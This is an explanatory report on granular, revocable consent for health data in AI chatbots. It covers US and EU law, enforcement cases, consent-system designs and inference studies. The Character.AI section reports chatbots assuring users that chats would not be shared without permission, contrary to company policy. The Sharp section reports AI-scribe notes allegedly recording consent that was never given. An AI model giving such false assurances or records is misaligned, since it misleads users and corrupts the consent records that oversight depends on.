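Washington State law requires a company to get her signed authorization before selling her data. The authorization must name the buyer and describe what the buyer will do with the data. It must be a separate document, it expires after a year, and she can revoke it at any time. The company can't make the service conditional on her signature. So if it wanted to sell her message to an advertising firm, it would have to give her a form naming that firm, and answer her question about sertraline even if she refused to sign.

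Withdrawing consent stops future collection or sharing. To have existing data removed, she would use the act's separate right to deletion. The company must then delete her data from its systems, including backups, and tell the outside companies it shared the data with to do the same. This right is much stronger than revoking a HIPAA authorization. Data that she authorized the company to sell is less protected, because the authorization must state that the buyer may pass the data on and that the section's protections may no longer apply. According to IAPP's *Washington's My Health, My Data Act*, people can sue companies for violating any part of the act, so they don't have to wait for a regulator.

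The act's wording causes a problem for relatives, much as the GDPR does. A company may collect data without consent when it needs the data for a service requested by the person "to whom such consumer health data relates". The sister's bipolar disorder relates to the sister, who didn't request the service. If the company can link the diagnosis to her and the act covers her, the exception for requested services doesn't seem to apply, though a court might well avoid such an odd result.

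### The European Health Data Space

The European Health Data Space, an EU regulation on electronic health data that entered into force in March 2025, mostly gives people rights to restrict or refuse uses that the law already permits. Most of its rules on exchanging records and on secondary use apply only from March 2029, so there is no evidence yet of how well it works.

These rules would clearly cover the woman's message if her doctor wrote its contents into her electronic record. The regulation also covers data from wellness apps, but it is less clear whether it would cover a conversation with a general chatbot.

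For her own care, she could restrict health professionals' access to all or part of her record. She might hide the pregnancy from her dermatologist. The regulation requires a warning that restrictions may affect her care. A doctor who can't see that she stopped taking sertraline, for example, might misjudge her symptoms. In an emergency, a provider can override the restriction to protect her life.

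Under the regulation, nobody would ask a patient before secondary use of her health data. Researchers and companies would apply to a public body for a permit and analyse the data in a secure environment. Permitted purposes include research and training algorithms for health. The regulation bans some uses outright, including advertising and decisions that harm people in employment or insurance.

She could opt out of secondary use at any time without giving a reason, and later opt back in. But her opt-out would not stop work under permits that the public body had already issued, and a country may make exceptions for certain important public purposes. The right also doesn't entitle her to accept one study and refuse another. This approach takes far less of her time than Washington's rules, but gives her less control.

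### Proposed changes in the EU and new American state laws

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in a package called the Digital Omnibus. The proposal would make it easier for companies to treat AI development as a legitimate interest, one of the legal grounds for using personal data without consent. It would also allow some health data to remain in AI training sets if a company had taken steps to avoid collecting it and if removing it would take disproportionate effort. A company that trained on general chats could then argue that the sertraline message was in its data only incidentally. The European Parliament and the member states' governments must agree on a text before any of this becomes law.

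American states have been moving towards tighter rules for AI in therapy. Utah's H.B. 452, in force since May 2025, covers chatbots that hold conversations like those with a licensed therapist. Epstein Becker Green reports that the law requires disclosures, restricts the use and sale of personal information, and limits advertising.

Illinois's Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, enacted in August 2025, forbids companies from offering AI as a therapist, even if the client would agree. Licensed therapists may use AI for support tasks such as preparing notes. Before using it on a recorded or transcribed session, a therapist must tell the client in writing that AI will be used and for what purpose, and obtain consent. Accepting broad terms of use that describe AI alongside unrelated information does not count as consent.

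If the woman told an Illinois therapist about her sertraline in a session transcribed by an AI tool, the therapist would need her specific written consent to use the tool. She could revoke that consent, but the act's definition of consent doesn't specify what must happen to an existing transcript. The act also fits her original message poorly, because she was asking a general chatbot about a medicine and it is unclear when such an exchange becomes therapy.

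### BetterHelp and advertising

BetterHelp connects people online with human therapists, so this case did not involve health conversations with an AI. But before they could get help, new users had to describe their mental health to the company in a questionnaire that asked about depression, suicidal thoughts and medication. According to the FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order to Aid Public Comment*, BetterHelp assured people as they filled it in that their information would "stay private between you and your counselor".

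The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, alleged in March 2023 that BetterHelp had used this information for advertising, including by disclosing it to Facebook, Snapchat, Criteo and Pinterest. For example, BetterHelp allegedly sent users' email addresses to Facebook and disclosed that these users had previously been in therapy, so that Facebook could find similar people and show them BetterHelp advertisements. The FTC said this brought in tens of thousands of paying customers. It also accused BetterHelp of placing no limits on what the recipients did with the data, and of displaying a HIPAA seal although no agency or outside body had reviewed its compliance.

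Consent allegedly failed in two ways: BetterHelp didn't obtain users' express agreement to the disclosures, and its promises would have led users who believed them to expect no disclosures.

BetterHelp agreed to pay $7.8 million in partial refunds and accepted a 20-year order. The FTC approved the order 3–0 after reviewing 123 public comments. BetterHelp neither admitted nor denied the allegations, and no court ruled on them, so the case is evidence of what the FTC had reason to believe and what BetterHelp was willing to settle.

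The FTC's *Decision and Order* bans BetterHelp from disclosing treatment information to third parties for advertising, even if the user agrees. For other disclosures to third parties, the company must obtain "affirmative express consent" after describing the information, the purpose, the recipients and how to withdraw consent. That description can't be part of a privacy policy or terms of service. If the same rules applied to the woman's chatbot, the company running it could ask her permission to share her message with a university for research, but not with a drug company for targeted advertising.

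The order has exceptions that would matter for AI. It doesn't count a contractor as a third party if the contractor uses data only on BetterHelp's instructions. It also doesn't count an organisation that uses the data only for internal research to develop BetterHelp's products, if that use is reasonably necessary and proportionate to the purpose for which BetterHelp collected the data. A chatbot company under a similar order might argue that an outside firm could help train its model without new consent.

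BetterHelp also had to list everyone who had received data without consent, tell them to delete it, and demand written confirmation. This is closer to recalling data than anything a HIPAA revocation offers, but the order couldn't by itself guarantee that Facebook or the other recipients would comply. The deletion demand also resulted from a federal investigation, years after some of the disclosures, rather than from users' own choices.

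### Sharp HealthCare and the recorded visits

In November 2025, a patient named Jose Saucedo filed a proposed class action in San Diego against Sharp HealthCare, a large hospital and clinic group. According to the complaint, the clinic recorded his routine appointment that July with an ambient AI scribe from the company Abridge without asking him, and he learned of the recording only when he read his notes. The complaint also alleges that the notes falsely stated that he had been told about the recording and had consented.

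HIPAA would be a weak basis for this claim, because drafting a clinical note is part of treatment. The suit relies instead on California law, which requires everyone in a confidential conversation to consent to a recording and separately protects medical information. Saucedo is asking the court to let him represent other patients whose visits Sharp recorded, who could number more than 100,000 by the complaint's estimate.

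The complaint gives only one side's account, and its allegations are not proof. A court would have to decide whether staff asked Saucedo for consent, whether any notice they gave was enough, and whether Abridge counts as an outside party or as a tool of the clinic. Proving what happened at his visit would not show how often doctors at Sharp or elsewhere failed to ask.

The alleged statement in the notes is the most troubling part. Clinics commonly document consent with a standard sentence, which either a doctor or software can insert. If that sentence appears whether or not anybody asked the patient, every medical record will show valid consent. An auditor could detect the problem only by listening to the recordings or asking patients what happened.

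The complaint also alleges that when Saucedo asked to have the recording deleted, Sharp told him that the vendor kept recordings for about 30 days and could not delete his immediately. If so, his refusal came too late to prevent the recording and had little effect on how long the vendor kept it.

### OpenAI and the deleted chats

On 13 May 2025 Judge Ona Wang, a federal magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete, including chats that users had asked it to delete and chats that privacy laws might require it to delete. The order came from a copyright suit against OpenAI by *The New York Times* and other publishers, in which most of the company's users had no part. The publishers argued that the chats OpenAI was deleting might contain evidence, such as people using ChatGPT to obtain the text of articles.

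OpenAI normally removed deleted chats from its systems within 30 days. If the woman had written her message that June and deleted it the next morning, it would have disappeared from her chat history, but OpenAI would have had to keep a copy. The order applied to ordinary free and paid accounts, but not to ChatGPT Enterprise or to business customers with an agreement that OpenAI would retain none of their data.

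OpenAI objected that the order forced it to break its privacy commitments, but a district judge upheld the order in June. Individual users tried to intervene and failed. The duty to preserve new chats ended on 26 September 2025, after the parties reached an agreement that Wang approved. This did not automatically free OpenAI to delete data it had already preserved.

The facts here are mostly undisputed because they come from the court's own orders. The preservation order did not establish that OpenAI misled anyone or that its users' consent was invalid, and it did not require OpenAI to give the chats to the other side. OpenAI said it stored the data separately and allowed only a small legal and security team to access it. The court later required OpenAI to produce a sample of 20 million chats with identifying details removed, which is a more serious intrusion than preservation for anyone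 whose chat was in the sample.

A permission system could not have prevented this. A user who turned off training, refused memory and deleted every chat could still have had those chats kept. Epstein Becker Green warns that subpoenas and court orders can reach health data on consumer platforms, and doubts that people fully appreciate the risk. An honest company would tell users at the delete button that a court can delay deletion. Collecting less data protects users better, since a company can't preserve a message it never stored. The order was unusually broad, though, and we can't tell from one case how often courts will issue others like it.

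### Character.AI and the sale of users' chats

Character.AI lets people talk to AI characters, mostly for entertainment, but some present themselves as therapists or doctors. *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Hong, 2026) reports that children told these characters about self-harm, eating disorders and suicidal thoughts. The company filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 and set out to sell its platform, including users' chats.

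Character.AI's chatbots had given users the impression that their conversations would not be shared without their permission. *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (Smalley, 2026) describes a court filing in which the US Justice Department's bankruptcy office quoted a chatbot's answer to whether conversations would be shared, "Not without your explicit permission." *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* (Jones, 2026) reports that consumer groups got a similar assurance when they tested a "therapist" character. A language model generated these answers, and they contradicted the company's written policy, which allowed it to transfer personal information if the business was sold. A user who asked in the chat could easily have taken the answer as the company's word.

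The written policy mattered because US bankruptcy law restricts sales of personal information that breach a company's privacy policy. If the policy in force when the company files for bankruptcy forbids the transfer, the court can approve the sale only after a privacy ombudsman has been appointed. Character.AI argued that its policy already permitted the transfer, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026). The Justice Department called the policy "ambiguous" and noted that the company had updated it on 1 July, while looking for a buyer. It wanted the company to show what earlier versions had contained and how it had told users about the changes. In November, Oregon's attorney general announced that a court-appointed monitor would review the proposed sale of user data (Nguyen, 2026, *Keeping Kids Safe*).

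The first bidder for the platform, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, was formed one day before Character.AI chose its $10 million offer. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*, examined the signed contract, which required a court order approving the transfer "without requiring any further consent of any third parties". Character.AI's promises in the contract about user consent and privacy would expire when the sale closed, and the buyer accepted no privacy rules after that.

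Forty-two attorneys general objected to the sale of Character.AI's assets. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026) reports more than 21 million US accounts, more than 2.1 million of them registered to minors. The coalition argued that state law barred the company from selling sensitive chats and chats that users had written as minors. Hong reports that it asked the court to reject the terms of the sale or at least exclude children's conversations and other sensitive information. The court had not ruled on these arguments by early December.

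Sources disagree about what users could have withdrawn after a sale. Oregon's justice department claimed that a buyer would not have to honour requests to delete data, according to *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users’ Private Chats* (Duncan, 2026). Sydney Saubestre, a privacy analyst at the Center for Democracy and Technology, told Smalley that the old privacy policy would bind the buyer, but that the buyer could change its practices if users consented. Both could be partly right, since the contract might add no duties while state privacy laws still gave some users a right to deletion. Washington's rule about named buyers might not help, because the act's definition of a sale excludes transfers of a company's assets in bankruptcy that otherwise comply with the act.

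On 2 December the company announced that Smirks and Pangs had won the auction with a bid of more than $32 million. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company denies that this is a sale to a data buyer and says user information will move with the platform so that people can keep their accounts and chat histories. Under-18 users' accounts and associated data will not transfer. The court must still approve the sale, and a hearing is scheduled for 7 and 8 December.

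Excluding minors' accounts meets part of what the attorneys general requested. But they also wanted to protect chats that people wrote as minors, and a 19-year-old's account may contain conversations from when she was 16. The exclusion might also miss a child who gave a false age at sign-up. For adults, the plan treats their original acceptance of the privacy policy as sufficient consent, whatever they have told a "therapist" since then.

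The company's reason for moving the data is partly sound. Many users would be upset to lose years of conversations, and a new owner can't run the service for them without their accounts. Saubestre proposed that customers should at least have to opt in before the buyer receives their data. Users who wanted to keep their characters could opt in, and silence would no longer count as agreement. Creditors would bear most of the cost, because many people would never answer the email and the platform would be worth less without them.

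## How granular, revocable permissions are designed

If Character.AI's users had to opt in before a buyer received their chats, each would be asked one extra question, once. Other designs handle many such questions over several years. Researchers developed most of these designs for medical records and biobanks, so the designs need some changes to suit health conversations.

### Tiered, dynamic and meta consent

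Tiered consent splits one agreement into several questions on the same form. *An e-consent framework for tiered informed consent for human genomic research* (Tamuhla, Tiffin and Allie, 2022) offers a template with eleven separate consents, based on the authors' experience in South Africa. A participant might join a diabetes study and let the researchers read her medical records, but refuse to let them use her DNA to study ancestry. She answers each question right after hearing it explained, with a trained staff member there to help. She can later withdraw from everything or only from the parts she selects. The researchers store the answers in a database, so they can quickly check which samples they may reuse.

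A chatbot company could easily copy this layout, but providing the member of staff would probably be harder. A tiered form also covers only the uses its designers anticipated.

*Dynamic consent* (Kaye, Whitley and colleagues, 2014) describes an online system in which people can see how researchers use their samples and data, agree to new projects, and change earlier consent choices. Participants can ask to hear about every study, or give broad consent and receive no updates. They can also pause messages, for example if their illness gets worse. The biobank or research team decides which options to offer.

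Critics object that dynamic consent will wear people out with requests. Kaye and colleagues reply that it is a tool for collecting and managing any kind of consent, including broad consent. This answers the objection as long as the broad option is easy to find. But a participant who chooses that option and never logs in again gets little more than ordinary broad consent.

In this design, software also attaches people's preferences to their data as machine-readable rules, known as sticky policies, so a laboratory receives the conditions on use along with the data. Encryption can enforce some of these rules. One technique, homomorphic encryption, lets a computer analyse data without decrypting it. Once a recipient has a readable copy, though, the rules protect the participant only if the recipient follows them.

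Meta consent lets people choose in advance how researchers should ask for their consent. Ploug and Holm (2017), in *Eliciting meta consent for future secondary research use of health data*, built an app that offered Danish adults four answers for each type of data and research: always ask, ask rarely (by seeking consent to broad categories of research), always allow, or never allow. The app also estimated how many requests a user's choices would lead to and how much those choices would restrict research. In a full system, people could change their answers at any time and would get regular reminders to review them.

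Of the 1,000 people invited, 221 completed the app, typically in a little over four minutes. For private commercial research, 62% of them wanted researchers to ask every time and 4% refused. For public research, 45% chose "always allow". Because most of those invited did not take part, these figures may not hold for Danes in general, but they show that a single yes or no would have misrepresented many participants' preferences.

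### Defaults, expiry dates and questions during the chat

A standing default is a general answer that applies until the person makes an exception. For instance, the woman who wrote the sertraline message might refuse all sharing except with her own doctor. In *Designing and Evaluating Granular Consent for Data Sharing in Cardiac Disease Prevention*, Pakianathan, Islambouli and colleagues (2026) consulted five experts and then showed prototypes to seven heart patients. The patients wanted shortcuts for recipients they trusted, such as doctors and researchers, and finer control over sharing with insurers and policymakers. Pakianathan and colleagues therefore suggest basing defaults on how much a person trusts each recipient. The sample was tiny, and all seven patients already tracked their own health.

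The experts also wanted people to be able to see and set how long an organisation keeps their data. An expiry date protects people who forget they gave permission, because the permission ends automatically. It suits data about the woman's pregnancy, which will be over in months. It would be a bad choice for a drug allergy, because a chatbot that no longer had the allergy on record could give dangerous advice.

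A company can also ask for permission during the conversation, when a new use comes up. In *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, Christakis (2026) recommends that chatbots disclose sharing with another service at the moment it happens and give users a way to turn it off. He also wants companies to tell users, where feasible, when they send a conversation for human review. A user asked during the conversation knows what she has written, which she couldn't know at sign-up. But if she is upset and waiting for an answer, she may tap whatever dismisses the question. The company could leave questions about training or research until the chat ends.

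Pakianathan and colleagues suggest that people could set their permissions by discussing them with an AI. This might help the woman understand her options, but Character.AI's chatbots gave users assurances about data sharing that contradicted Character.AI's policy. It would be safer to record a permission only after she confirms it on a screen with fixed wording.

### Sealed Mode

Christakis's main proposal, Sealed Mode, requires much less of the user. She would enter a clearly labelled part of the chatbot for health and wellbeing, where strict protections apply by default. The company would not use her conversations for advertising, and would train on them only under narrow safety exceptions. Staff could not pick them at random for quality checks, and the company would delete them quickly. If she agreed, the chatbot could keep a health profile with details such as her medicines and allergies.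 She could view or delete this profile at any time, and the company could not use it in her other chats.

Many chatbots already offer temporary chats, but these mainly keep a conversation out of the user's history and rarely limit which staff can read it. Nothing from a temporary chat carries over to later conversations either, which is inconvenient for someone who wants the chatbot to remember that she is pregnant.

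Christakis wants technical limits to back up the company's promises. These could include separate encrypted storage, permanent logs of staff access, and secure hardware that processes data without letting the operator see it. Apple's Private Cloud Compute and Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp already use such hardware for consumer AI. However, both discard the data after each task, while a sealed health profile would have to be kept between tasks.

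One objection is that people would use Sealed Mode to hide harmful requests. Christakis would restrict the mode to health topics and allow automated checks for dangers such as imminent self-harm. Staff could read a conversation only if it met defined criteria, and the company would have to document each case. The company would therefore need to tell users on the screen that staff could still read a sealed chat in some cases. Christakis insists on independent verification but leaves open whether a standards body, a regulator or someone else should oversee the system.

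Sealed Mode would protect the sister's diagnosis as well as the woman's own details, because the same limits cover the whole conversation and no software has to sort it. Its main weakness is that it protects only what she says while using it, and users of OpenAI's separate health space had most of their health conversations outside it. A company could offer to move a chat into Sealed Mode when it detected health information, but it would already have received that message under its ordinary rules.

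### A permission as a record

To apply a person's choices automatically, software needs them in a consistent form. A basic permission record has seven fields: the type of data, the operation, its purpose, the recipient, a start date, an expiry date, and a status. Suppose the woman writes her message on 5 December 2026 and gives these answers:

| Data type | Operation | Purpose | Recipient | Start | Expiry | Status |
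|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole message | Read | Answer her question | Chatbot company | 5 Dec 2026 | 5 Jan 2027 | Granted |
| Pregnancy | Remember | Later health answers | Chatbot company | 5 Dec 2026 | 1 June 2027 | Granted |
| Medicines | Share | Research | Universities | 5 Dec 2026 | 5 Dec 2027 | Granted |
| Mental health | Share | Any | Anyone | 5 Dec 2026 | None | Refused |
| All data | Train | Any | Anyone | 5 Dec 2026 | None | Refused |

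When someone wants to use her data, the software compares the request with these records. A record covers a type of data in the request if it includes that type, the operation, the purpose and the recipient, and if the request falls between its start and expiry dates. A cautious rule is then:

*Allow the request only if, for every type of data in it, at least one granted record covers that type and no refused or withdrawn record does.*

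Under this rule, a missing answer counts as no. The software could ask her for an answer, but would have to wait until she gave one. An expired permission also counts as a missing answer.

If two records of a user's choices conflict, the refusal takes precedence, even if it is older, because people sometimes give answers without realising it. In February 2026, Christakis found that at least two of five major chatbots treated a thumbs-up or thumbs-down as permission to train on the entire conversation, even if the user had opted out of training. Under this rule, a thumbs-up would not permit training unless the user changed the training setting itself.

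Another option is to let the narrower record take precedence. She could then refuse all sharing but make an exception for one university. However, that exception would still apply if she later chose "stop all sharing". Under the cautious rule, she can get the same result more safely by allowing sharing with that university and leaving everything else unanswered.

Meta consent settings can conflict. In Ploug and Holm's app, someone could choose "always allow" for her patient record and "always ask" for commercial research. If a company wanted her record for research, both settings would apply, and the cautious solution is to ask her.

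A withdrawn permission has to count as a refusal, because otherwise a broader permission might still apply. Suppose a patient has allowed research on all her data and, separately, on her pregnancy data. If she withdrew the second permission and the software only deleted it, the first would still allow research on her pregnancy data.

### Checking the sertraline message

The first record lets the chatbot read her whole message, including what she wrote about her sister, and reply to it. A contractor who wants to read the message to improve the service is denied access, because no record covers that use. The message also can't be used for training, because she refused that use.

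The chatbot is allowed to remember the user's pregnancy, but not that she stopped taking sertraline, because she didn't give it permission to remember medicines. From 1 June, it can no longer use the memory of her pregnancy either.

Suppose a university requests the message for research. The software finds four types of data in it: medicines, pregnancy, mental health and family history. She has allowed universities to receive information about her medicines. But she refused to share anything about her mental health and gave no answer on pregnancy or family history, so the request fails.

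If the university asks only for the name of the medicine, the result depends on how the software labels sertraline. The request succeeds if sertraline is labelled only as a medicine, but the woman's refusal to share mental health information blocks it if sertraline also carries that label. The rule is precise, but someone has to decide what each term reveals, and she may never see that decision.

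The rule also doesn't check whether a person had the right to give a permission. If a user allowed her family history to be shared, the software would release her sister's diagnosis. To prevent this, the designers would have to add a fixed limit on the use of facts about relatives. A company that discloses a chat under a court order should also record the disclosure as a legal exception, so that nobody later mistakes it for one the user agreed to.

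### FHIR and SMART

Medical software already has a standard format for consent records. It is part of FHIR, a set of standards for exchanging health data published by HL7. HL7's *Resource Consent* has equivalents for all seven fields in the table above. "Actor" can identify the recipient, "action" is the operation, "purpose" is the reason for it, and "period" contains the start and end dates. Several fields can describe the data, including codes for specific medical facts and labels for sensitive information. FHIR splits the table's status field into one field that shows whether the record is active and another that shows whether the decision is to permit or deny.

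A FHIR consent starts with a general decision, followed by exceptions, which can have exceptions of their own. *StructureDefinition FASTConsent* gives the example of a patient who permits access to all her health information except mental health records. The cautious rule would give the same result here. The results differ when someone makes an exception to a refusal, such as "share nothing, except my medicines with my pharmacist". FHIR can express that exception, but the cautious rule would let the refusal override it. Two systems could therefore interpret the same record differently unless they agree on how to resolve conflicts. The draft of the next version of HL7's *Resource Consent* adds guidance on this.

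A consent record can also reveal the information it is meant to protect. An entry such as "do not share my pregnancy" suggests that the patient is pregnant. HL7 acknowledges this problem and notes that systems often pass on only part of a patient's consent statement.

The standard doesn't cover enforcement, which HL7 expects separate access-control systems to handle. SMART on FHIR, which connects apps to medical records, handles part of it. If the woman links her hospital record to a chatbot, she logs in through the hospital's patient portal and sees which data the app is requesting. Once she approves, the hospital's system issues a digital token, which the app presents with each request for data.

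An app's access token carries "scopes" that limit what the app can do. For example, the scope *patient/MedicationRequest.rs* lets an app read ("r") and search ("s") one patient's prescriptions ("MedicationRequest"). The token is issued to a particular app and can expire. A hospital can use scopes to stop a chatbot from reading a patient's lab results. But scopes don't include a purpose, so the hospital can't tell whether the chatbot uses the patient's prescriptions to answer a question or to train a model. Once the chatbot has a copy of the data, its own software has to check the purpose.

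FHIR also works best with data that somebody has already sorted. A prescription has its own entry and code, so a rule can easily include or exclude it. The woman's message mixes several kinds of information in one piece of text, so a rule about pregnancy can't work until software detects the mention of pregnancy. Standards for AI uses are at an early stage. For example, *Consent About AI* (Moehrke, 2026) presents an unofficial draft for recording choices about these uses in FHIR.

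### iAGREE and its thirty switches

iAGREE is an American web portal where patients decide which parts of their medical records and which biological samples to share with researchers. It handles de-identified data, not conversations with AI. Hu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Supporting Patients in Managing Electronic Health Records and Biospecimens Consent for Research*, describe its three main functions.

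In iAGREE, patients first set defaults for each type of data and each kind of organisation. When a study asks for data, the system fills in their answers from these defaults. Patients can read about the study and accept or decline it. They can also agree to take part but withhold certain data, and can explain why. They can see and change their earlier decisions in a consent history.

The defaults save time, but she still decides about each study. Soohoo, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Development of the authentication and authorization processes for the iAgree portal*, state that no data moves until the patient explicitly agrees to that study. The portal records each choice and each change in a log that nobody can edit. This would make it hard to alter a patient's answer later, but it could not prevent a false first entry, which is what allegedly happened at Sharp HealthCare. Soohoo and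 colleagues tested the login system and the linking of records at three health systems, using twelve test accounts and no real patients.

The prototype that Lu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Granular Sharing of De-Identified Data—But Will Patients Engage?*, used in a patient survey has ten types of data:

- demographic information
- social and economic information
- genetic information
- mental health
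- sexual and reproductive health
- pregnancy
- family health history
- biological samples
- immunisations
- other clinical information

Patients can set each of these separately for non-profit organisations, for-profit companies and government agencies, so they make at most 30 yes-or-no choices. A chatbot that offered the same switches separately for memory, human review, training and research would have 120.

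Defaults reduce the work of setting permissions, but who benefits depends on whether the switches start at yes or no. Suppose a patient wants to allow all sharing except giving companies her mental health data. If all 30 switches start at yes, she changes one; if they start at no, she changes 29. Someone who wants to share almost nothing has fewer to change if they start at no. Starting at no still seems right for secondary uses, since it protects people who ignore the screen.

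Many people may never use detailed permission settings. *Individuals’ preferences for future biological sample and genomic data sharing* reports that only 23.5% of participants in an Australian genetic screening project made specific choices about future research when they had the option. The default settings can therefore matter more than the number of options.

Grouping also reduces the work for patients. If they chose only by type of organisation, they would have three switches with eight possible combinations, but they could not share immunisation records with a university while keeping genetic data from it. A good compromise is to show the three general switches first and let people open any of them to see the ten types of data. The experts in Pakianathan and colleagues' study suggested a similar hierarchy, grouped by purpose.

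Hu and colleagues report that some people who tested iAGREE asked for a "Select All" button to approve several studies at once. This would save time but bring back something close to all-or-nothing consent. Others liked the "Not Applicable" answer, which let them skip questions, such as those about pregnancy, without losing any real choice.

The categories can also mislead people. In the prototype's examples, "mental health information" covers visits to a psychiatrist and screening tests, while medications come under "other general clinical information". If the woman switched off mental health and left general clinical information on, a system that followed these categories literally would share her sertraline prescription. The designers could avoid this by placing medicines that reveal a sensitive condition in both categories and withholding them if either category is switched off.

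### What a withdrawal has to do

Suppose the woman changes her mind in March 2027. If she stops future collection, the chatbot receives nothing new from her hospital, which can cut off access by cancelling the app's token. If she stops future use, the company may keep her message but not use it for any purpose for which she has withdrawn consent. Its software has to check each new request and cancel tasks already waiting to run. Erasure goes furthest, because the company has to find and delete every copy, including those in memories, reviewers' files and backups. If it has trained a model on the message, deleting the text does not by itself remove what the model learned.

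A user may want to stop her chat from being used in research but keep it so that she can read it again. A single "withdraw" button would be ambiguous unless the screen showed whether it also deleted the chat.

Other organisations may have her data too. The company needs a log of what it sent, to whom and when, so that it can notify each recipient. If the university passed the message to a contractor, it must notify the contractor. Each recipient should confirm what it has stopped or deleted, and the company should then tell the woman which recipients have not replied. If anyone failed to log a transfer, notice of the withdrawal will not reach whoever holds that copy.

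Sticky policies, which are usage rules attached to each copy of a patient's data, help only if recipients keep them up to date. Rules attached in December will not include the patient's withdrawal of consent the following March. The recipient has to check for changes before each use, or the company that shared the data has to send them.

De-identification makes withdrawal harder. If the university receives the message without her name or a code linking it to her, it can't tell which message to delete. Christakis describes a similar problem with Google's Gemini. Google can keep human-reviewed chats for up to three years, disconnected from the user's account, even after the user deletes their activity. A coded link would make it possible to find and delete such copies when someone withdraws, but it would also make that person easier to identify.

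In iAGREE, patients can withdraw consent for a whole study or for certain types of data until the researchers receive the data. After that, patients can change their preferences to prevent future use, but they can't recall what they have already shared. Soohoo and colleagues' log records a withdrawal without removing any medical data.

Alternatively, researchers could analyse the data in a secure environment, as the European Health Data Space will require, instead of receiving copies. The environment's operator could then leave the woman's message out of the next analysis, although finished results would still reflect it. Researchers would have less freedom in how they work, and patients would have to trust the operator.

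## Technical tests: inference, free text and deletion

The permission rules above depend on software that can detect what a message reveals. In the sertraline example, the university's request failed partly because the software had classified the message as related to mental health. If the woman withdraws consent, the company also needs software to find her words wherever it has stored them, and it may have trained a model on them. Researchers have tested these abilities, though mostly on hospital notes and simulated chats rather than real conversations with AI.

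### Inference

In *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (October 2026), Wang, Keedy and colleagues tested how much of a person's profile a language model can recover from one chat. They drew 240 profiles from a national US health survey, with equal numbers of people in low, moderate and serious distress. Claude Sonnet 4.6 played each person, with instructions to speak casually and keep personal details private. GPT-5.4 played a supportive chatbot that couldn't see the profile. GPT-5.4 then read each transcript and made up to three guesses about each of 21 attributes, such as age, occupation, diagnoses and counselling history.

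On average, the model found enough evidence to guess nine of the 21 attributes. Its first guess was right 76.5% of the time, and at least one of its three guesses was right 94.3% of the time. It therefore recovered 33% of the average profile counting only first guesses, and 41% counting all three. In the worst case it got 15 attributes right, which described a 43-year-old married mother with a master's degree who treated patients in a hospital and had anxiety and depression.

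In 239 of the 240 conversations, the model recovered at least one of six sensitive mental health attributes, and in 45% it recovered all six. These figures overstate its accuracy because it had three guesses at each attribute, and one attribute is a distress score with only three levels, so three guesses always include the right one. But the model identified people's mental health conditions on its first guess in 92.5% of conversations. Longer chats revealed only slightly more, so keeping the chat short would not have helped much.

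The study counts an attribute as disclosed whenever the model found evidence for it, whether the user stated it or the model deduced it, so some of the recovered facts may have been stated outright. It also doesn't report how well someone could guess these attributes without reading the transcript. The simulated users talked about their mental health far more than real people do. The severity of their depression came up in 86% of the simulated chats, against 27% of the real counselling transcripts that Wang and colleagues used for comparison. The person's sex came up in 25% of the simulated chats and 86% of the real transcripts. Real chats may therefore expose less about mental health than the simulated ones did, and more about who the person is.

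The study provides little evidence about the sertraline message, because the model guessed at current medicines in only 12 conversations and never guessed at pregnancy. Its first guess about medicines was correct in 10 of the 12.

Withholding one category of information can fail even without a language model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of a chatbot's users have depression, and that 30% of those users take sertraline, compared with 3% of everyone else. Of 1,000 users, 100 have depression, and 30 of these take the drug. Of the other 900, 27 take it. Someone who learns only that a user takes sertraline knows that she is one of 57 people, 30 of whom have depression:

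P(depression | sertraline) = (0.10 × 0.30) / (0.10 × 0.30 + 0.90 × 0.03) = 0.030 / 0.057 ≈ 53%

If she shares her medicines but refuses to share anything about her mental health, the recipient's estimate still rises from 10% to about 53%.

More clues raise the probability further. Suppose she also mentions waking at four every morning, and that this is three times as common among people with depression as among people without it, whether or not they take sertraline. The odds of depression rise from 30:27 to 90:27, a probability of 77%. People often supply such clues. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026) flagged personal disclosures in about 35% of 1.24 million real ChatGPT messages, and found that such disclosures kept appearing in users' later conversations.

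*Reconsidering Open‐Ended Consent for Biospecimen and Health Record Research* points out that the preamble to the European Health Data Space regulation recognises that people may want to hide "data on specific medication which could reveal other sensitive issues". Software could still check the hidden medicines for dangerous interactions. iAGREE could withhold such medicines along with the condition, but that would hide the sertraline and not the early waking, which most people wouldn't think of as health data.

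A service therefore can't truthfully tell the woman that switching off "mental health" will keep her mental health private from everyone who receives the rest of her data. It can promise to apply the same limits to what it infers as to what she typed, for example by using neither for advertising. It could also show her some of what a chat reveals. Wang and colleagues suggest ending the conversation with a summary that separates what the user stated from what software could infer. The service would have to say that the summary is incomplete, because a better model might infer more.

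### Sensitive passages in free text

An Indiana trial that let patients restrict access to their medical records left free-text notes unredacted. To redact such notes, software first has to find the sensitive passages, and the simplest way is to search for words on a list. *Prevalence of Sensitive Terms in Clinical Notes Using Natural Language Processing Techniques* searched notes from a children's hospital for terms related to substance use, mental health, reproductive health and home environment. A search for "depression" will also match notes that rule it out, such as "no history of depression".

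Newer systems either learn from passages that people have labelled or give a general language model written instructions for picking out matching passages. The software can then label each passage, and the permission rule acts on the label. HL7 has categories of sensitive information for this purpose, though *Physicians’ Perspectives on HL7 Information Policy Sensitive Value Set* recommends validating them with patients' data or patients' own views.

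Recall is the share of sensitive passages that a labelling system finds, and any it misses leave private information exposed. Precision is the share of flagged passages that are sensitive. A system with low precision removes text that a doctor or researcher could have used.

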